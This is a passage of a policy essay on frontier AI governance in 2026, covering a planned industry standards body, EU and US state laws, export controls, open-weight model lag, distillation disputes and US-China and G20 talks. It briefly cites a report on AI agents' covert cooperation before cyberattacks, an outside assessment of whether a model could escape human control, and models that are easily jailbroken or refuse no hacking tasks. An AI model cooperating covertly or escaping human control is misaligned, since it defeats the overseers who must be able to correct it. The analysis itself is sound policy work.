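Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping rules for one's own benefit. His November proposals do resemble things Anthropic has already begun, such as admitting embedded evaluators. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also wants the law to be able to block the training or release of powerful models. That would constrain Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

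### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that would test these arguments. The idea became public on July 14, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, according to the Chinese financial news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on the organisation, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

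The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It was still being planned when The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described it in late September, and it was expected to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

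#### Members and powers

SAFA would turn companies' existing voluntary promises into standards of practice. It would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release, and certify auditors. Its founders haven't decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI does some of this work now, but 李 reports that some working group members doubt it has enough resources.

Membership is also undecided. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so its founders could influence which competitors have to comply.

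This founding group is poorly suited to the weakest-link problem. SAFA could help somewhat by raising Google's safeguards to the level of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but SpaceXAI, whose Grok was the cheapest model to break, is not a founder.

US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its rules. SAFA would have no government oversight, and Stan reports that its enforcement powers haven't been set out. If a company could leave whenever a rule became expensive, it would face little penalty for being lax beyond embarrassment.

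#### Antitrust and criticism

The lack of government oversight also creates an antitrust risk. Competitors may usually agree on how to test a product, but a joint promise to delay new models could look like a cartel agreeing to restrict supply. Standards can also exclude rivals. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit, and the US Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that they weren't immune from antitrust liability. If hosted-model companies voted for a rule that open-weight developers couldn't meet, they would invite the same accusation.

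SAFA could reduce this risk by publishing its evidence, giving outsiders a vote and letting excluded companies appeal. Its choice of leaders will also matter. 李 names Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser, and he advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A respected expert with that connection might judge OpenAI's models fairly, but a competitor that failed an assessment would have an obvious reason to complain about a conflict of interest.

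Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that the former Meta executive Nick Clegg was also critical. According to 李, some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to new competitors. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and politicians sometimes create one mainly to answer public concern. This doubt is reasonable because three of SAFA's founders also founded the Forum. SAFA would add something if it could test models and publish failures, which the Forum doesn't do.

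### Voluntary and binding rules in December 2026

Governments can compel firms to take part and penalize violations, powers an industry body lacks. Existing rules use these powers unevenly, and most let developers choose their own safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a proposal that names no author, would have the US government choose the safeguards instead.

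| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act binds all providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; signing the Code is optional | Providers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks, but largely choose how |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers in full, smaller ones in part | Mainly disclosure, though large developers must follow their own published frameworks |
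| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure and incident reports |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Federal agencies; companies only through powers Congress has already granted | No safeguards that bind companies by its own force |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody by law; six companies signed | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
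| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Nobody yet; it is aimed at developers of the most advanced models | Specific safeguards for each level of hazard |

#### The European Union

The EU comes closest to a common rule with a serious penalty. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the rule covers even a small company that trains a very large model. Releasing the model's parameters doesn't exempt the company.

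The Code of Practice is one way to show compliance with the Act. It gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data, screening requests and restricting access, but doesn't prescribe a particular combination. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

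The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including exemptions from some reporting. This approach is close to right, because it reduces paperwork without exempting dangerous models from safeguards. Whether it works will depend on how the European Commission applies it.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. That might well exceed what the company gained from lax safeguards. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

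#### California and New York

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York both require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its full requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, instead of California's usual 15 days.

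Neither law sets a standard for how good a filter must be, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. SB 53 does discourage large developers from publishing a strong framework and then ignoring it, since California can fine them for breaking their own rules. But this gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because it would be harder to show that a rival with vaguer commitments had broken them.

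The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that meets the revenue threshold. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer could lose more by delaying a popular model for a week. The laws are more useful as a source of information that could help regulators, customers and competitors detect a company that has become lax.

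#### Federal action without a common rule

An executive order like the one of June 2 directs federal agencies and can't create a new duty for every developer without authority from Congress. But the government already has some strong powers, and ten days after the order it used one of them, export control, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This affected only Anthropic, although the company found in its tests that rival models could produce the same results. A powerful penalty can therefore leave firms on less equal terms if the government applies it to one company at a time.

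Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish it. Some details of dangerous tests should stay private, but if the criteria are secret too, outsiders can't check whether two companies with similar models got the same treatment.

The September accord covers more companies, including two that are not in SAFA's founding group. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

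The White House has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A date makes it easier to see who has complied. The administration was also considering making the accord legally binding, which would matter more, since a voluntary signatory that misses a deadline may face only bad publicity.

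#### A common hazard scale

The November framework proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on hazard levels for AI models. Each level would require certain safeguards, much as laboratories that handle more dangerous germs must meet higher biosafety levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models.

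This would address two weaknesses of the state laws. A company couldn't choose its own easy standard, and an examiner could find a weak filter before an attacker did. It would also base the rules on danger rather than revenue. However, the proposal specifies civil liability only for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. It specifies no penalty for a company that sells a poorly protected chatbot to the public, although that penalty is what changes a firm's choice in the two-firm game.

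Hashim and colleagues report that three bills before Congress would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A published licensing rule would at least let a company see whether its rivals had passed the same test. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer might still have to satisfy several regulators, which is easier for a large company.

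A rule that covers only developers would also miss some of the companies that give people access to models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose security requirements on both developers and inference providers, which run models for other people. Many customers use open-weight models through these providers. Requiring the providers to screen requests would put hosted open-weight models under rules similar to those for OpenAI's own products, but it wouldn't cover people who run the models on their own machines.

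## Whether common standards put nations on equal terms

A country's laws bind the companies within its reach, but attackers and downloadable models cross borders easily. Two countries can therefore have the same rules and still be in very different positions. "Equal terms" could mean that developers everywhere have the same duties, such as filtering dangerous requests. It could mean that users everywhere have the same access, so that a hospital in Nairobi can check its network with the same model that a hospital in Boston uses. Or it could mean that people everywhere have the same protection from attacks that AI makes easier.

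A rule can advance one of these aims and set back another:

| Rule | Same duties | Same access | Same protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries require the same filters on hosted models | Better | Little change | Better, until open-weight models can give the same help |
| One country keeps its best model from foreigners | No change | Worse | Worse for foreign defenders, unless attackers lose more than they do |
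| A developer releases a powerful model's weights | Worse, if rivals must monitor users | Better | Worse where repairs are slow |

### How long national safeguards last

Suppose one country requires strict safeguards on its developers' newest models. An attacker who can't get past them can wait until an open-weight model from a country with looser rules catches up, so the value of the safeguards depends on how long that takes.

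The research group Epoch AI found that in the early months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability. The gap was about the size of the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An undated analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at roughly 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar tasks.

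The leading open-weight model is now Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first among such models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index as of December 3. General indexes don't measure hacking specifically, but Kimi roughly matched Mythos 5, released four and a half months earlier, in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking tests. That gap fits the shorter estimates of how far open-weight models lag.

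The same lag protects countries unequally. Let L be the lag and R the time a defender needs to find and repair its flaws, both in months from the closed model's release. If the defender can use the closed model from the start, then

months exposed = max{0, R − L}

With a four-month lag, a bank that needs three months for repairs is never exposed, while a hospital network that needs ten is exposed for six. If the lag were nine months, the hospital would be exposed for only one. But if the hospital can't get the closed model and has to wait for the open-weight one, it starts repairs the same day attackers start work and is exposed for all ten months, however long the lag.

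Even fast repairs may not protect users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A user in any country who installed every update on the first day would still have been exposed for a time.

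### China's rules on safeguards

China regulates AI services closely, but its binding rules concentrate on different harms. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require public services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard, *TC260-003* (2024), requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and at most 5% of a set it should answer. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets any such limit on mistaken refusals.

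The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A model that writes exploits on request could probably still pass. The *Interim Measures* also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China, so they have little effect on a model that foreigners download and run.

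A separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, covers weapons and cyberattacks, but it is advisory and carries no penalties. Its first version, from 2024, warned that AI could let people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that version 3.0, from September 2026, explicitly covers loss of human control. Chinese officials have also announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI. Binding legislation could bring duties in China much closer to those in Europe, but no text exists yet, so it is unclear whether it will apply to open-weight releases.

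Chinese companies have recently begun to do more on safety on their own. Thorbecke cites an analysis which found that only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 model releases since 2021, apparently Chinese ones, came with a published safety report. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of severe risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Alibaba kept the stronger version of its latest flagship closed. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training.

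These steps bring Chinese practice closer to American practice on paper, but they have done less to improve protection so far. Zhipu reviewed GLM 5.3's security before releasing the weights in stages, yet that model wrote the Firefox exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

### The distillation dispute

American officials blame the short lag partly on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three US security agencies in September accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

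The American case has a commercial part and a security part. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and a company that copies a model's abilities through distillation avoids much of the cost of developing them. The security argument is that distillation gives a rival state abilities it couldn't easily steal by other means. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries don't need to break into American military systems, because they can collect the reasoning of the public models those systems rely on.

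Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. The method is indeed common and not in itself illegal, and American companies also use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A ban on the technique itself would therefore make little sense, though this doesn't answer the complaint about breaking a provider's terms.

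The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lag and give slow defenders more time if the official is right, but would barely change the lag if the other two are.

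Distillation may also copy some of the effects of safeguards, as The Decoder suspected had happened with Kimi K3. But Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking, so this protection clearly didn't last.

Measures against distillation can reduce access for people who have copied nothing. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies that are more than half owned from countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies are based. This makes large-scale copying harder to organise, but it would also exclude a Chinese-owned hospital in Singapore that only wants to check its network.

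### Which countries' defenders get access

A security worker in China or Russia can't legitimately apply for Mythos or Daybreak Red, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models there. In most other countries, access depends on the developer's vetting, and the US government can withdraw it, as became clear in June 2026.

*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the June export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along. A foreign bank that relied on Mythos for its defences would have had no rule to consult about when it might lose access.

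Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that the government wanted to block use by everyone, not just foreigners, and used export controls as a legal tool. If so, the unequal treatment of nations was largely a by-product of the law that happened to be available, though the people affected were still treated unequally.

Foreigners gain from American access when they use the same software as Americans. Mozilla says its Firefox team found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview and fixed them in Firefox 150, which protected users everywhere. But an American company has no reason to examine another country's tax system or a local bank's own code, so local defenders need access themselves.

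Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives similarly urged the government in an open letter in June to lift the restrictions, arguing that they could slow the people who repair flaws. Swire added that the United States harms its own security if its allies' infrastructure lacks the best defensive tools. Critics of the order also feared that companies abroad would turn to weaker tools or Chinese systems.

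China has an opening here, and Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Defenders who download an open model such as Kimi need nobody's approval and can't lose it to a foreign government's order, but the same is true for attackers. Britain has instead offered other countries AISI's expertise, which helps a government judge a model but doesn't by itself give a hospital permission to use one.

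Biologists abroad may face the same problem if US officials help choose members of Anthropic's programme for life scientists. Approval rates by country would show whether foreign applicants are at a disadvantage.

### What export regimes have done

Governments have tried for decades to control dual-use technology across borders, although export law uses the term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Centre for Future Generations' policy brief *Double-edged tech* discusses two regimes that could serve as models for AI. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each country then writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The EU's Regulation 2021/821 goes further because its list is directly binding in every member state.

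A shared export control list prevents a simple form of undercutting. If Germany and Japan both require a licence for a certain machine, a German maker can't lose a sale to a Japanese competitor merely because Japan doesn't require one. Exporters may still be treated differently, because under the Wassenaar Arrangement one government can approve a sale that another would refuse. Countries outside the arrangement, including China, have no vote on its lists.

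#### The exemption for public software

Both regimes exempt software that is "generally available to the public" because licensing can't keep a program from a foreign army if anyone can buy or download it, and the paperwork would fall mainly on honest exporters.

Applied to AI, this would probably exempt Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is available to anyone, but not Mythos 5, because Anthropic vets its users. The awkward result is that the more carefully a developer restricts a dangerous model, the more likely export law is to restrict it further. American regulators accepted this in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

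The exemption still makes sense for models that are already public, because nobody can recall the copies, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore a release that hasn't happened yet. A shared list for AI would therefore need a rule about publication, which the older regimes mostly avoid. It would also need to describe a general-purpose model by what it can do. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the regimes list software for developing weapons but don't explicitly cover general-purpose AI, and that the bodies running them may lack the expertise to test it.

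#### Effects on defenders and outsiders

Export controls have hindered defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar members added "intrusion software" to their list, aiming at companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. The definition also covered tools that defenders use, and security researchers complained that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a vulnerability. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 over the difficulty of complying. The members did not add exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response until 2017.

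Swire compares the Fable order to American controls on encryption, which the government treated as a munition in the early 1990s. Companies sold strong encryption at home and weak versions abroad until the Clinton administration loosened the rules. The weak versions harmed Americans too. In 2015 researchers found that many websites, including some US government sites, still accepted export-grade encryption, which left them open to eavesdropping.

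Controls on AI chips show how rules affect a country outside the group that sets them. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added limits on chip-making equipment in 2023. The Centre for Future Generations notes that these measures came from security concerns about China rather than a multilateral agreement on dual-use risks, and that China retaliated with export restrictions on raw materials. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

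Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they are allowed to buy, while they built their own supply chain, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were "probably many years behind". Exclusion from better chips seems to have slowed China and given it a reason to stop depending on American suppliers. Neither effect makes Chinese developers more willing to adopt safeguards that the United States recommends.

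### The Trump–Xi talks

The two countries have nevertheless started to talk about AI, and most of what they have put in writing dates from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms the agreement on the channel.

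The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Accounts of that meeting differ a good deal:

| Statement | Who made it | Written down? | Does it concern misuse safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control | Xi | Yes, in China's account, as Xi's own view | Only in the most general sense |
| The countries should cooperate more on "super intelligence" | Trump | Yes, in China's Chinese-language account | Not specified |
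| Some "joint guardrails" are required | Trump, to reporters | Not in China's account | Trump gave no details |
| Humans must be involved in major military actions | Bessent, on television | No, according to Voice of America | No |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives AI a single sentence and doesn't mention guardrails or military use. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) is fuller and reports that Trump named super intelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI, as a field for cooperation alongside farm products and energy. Both accounts come from Chinese state media, so an omission could reflect China's priorities rather than what the leaders said, and it is hard to hold one country to an agreement that only the other has described.

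On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. He could hold that view and still want guardrails between two countries, but it makes a binding treaty unlikely. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks.

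The incident channel is the part most relevant to misuse. If Moonshot learned that criminals were using Kimi against power stations, a working channel could get a warning to American operators within hours. But the published text doesn't define an AI incident, so the term could cover a jailbreak or only accidents with military systems. It also doesn't require either side to report incidents or respond to reports.

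### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
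- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and is "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

Burnham's main concern is human control over AI that improves itself, and only the last guardrail mentions misuse directly. Independent checks could cover misuse safeguards if the experts test filters and access programmes as well as the model's behaviour. The announcement doesn't say what a developer must do to keep a model from bad actors, or whether an open-weight release could satisfy that condition. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and those details may answer some of these questions.

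For now the compact is a proposal that no other government has signed. The United States could be the largest obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, describes a plan with a tight timetable that has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. A smaller "coalition of the willing", as the report's headline puts it, could agree sooner, but one without both the United States and China would lack the countries that make the strongest closed and open-weight models.

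Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Waiting spares British firms duties that their foreign rivals don't have, but it also recreates the problem in the two-firm game, since every government can give the same reason for waiting. Britain could require incident reports now at little cost to its firms, which would give it a working example to show other governments.

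### Who gains from a common standard

Countries that are behind in AI have reason to distrust a standard written by those ahead. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up.

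The suspicion is justified for some standards. A limit on how capable a new model may be would preserve the present ranking. A ban on releasing weights above a certain level would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. It would also hurt countries that rely on free downloads.

A standard that attaches safeguards to dangerous abilities applies first to whoever reaches those abilities first, which at present is usually an American company. Those who reach them later may even find compliance cheaper, since they can copy published methods. This holds only if the standard defines danger by what a model can do. Later developers are right to object if it defines danger by a certificate that only American auditors can issue.

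Countries that build no frontier models will receive the models, and the attacks, whatever they decide, and few can afford to test anything. Britain's latest budget alone put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Suppose a good testing programme costs $20 million a year. A hundred countries could share one for $200,000 each, and those that would otherwise test nothing would gain the most.

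That gain depends on whether the tests fit the country and whether the country can act on the results. A filter that works well in English may work badly in Amharic, and testers in London are unlikely to notice unless Ethiopian colleagues help to write the tests. A small country also has little power to make a developer fix the problems the tests reveal. If it threatens to ban the model, the developer may leave the market, and local defenders would lose the tool. A group of countries that accepted the same tests and acted together would have more bargaining power.

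Common standards are therefore easier to justify for tests and incident warnings than for limits on what countries may build. Published results don't prevent anyone from catching up, and a poor country can use them on the day they appear. Access would still need a separate arrangement. For instance, a national cybersecurity agency could vouch for its country's hospitals and water companies, which a developer in California can't easily check, and accept liability if an approved account is misused. Governments that the United States regards as adversaries would probably stay outside such a scheme, and their hospitals would keep relying on open-weight models.
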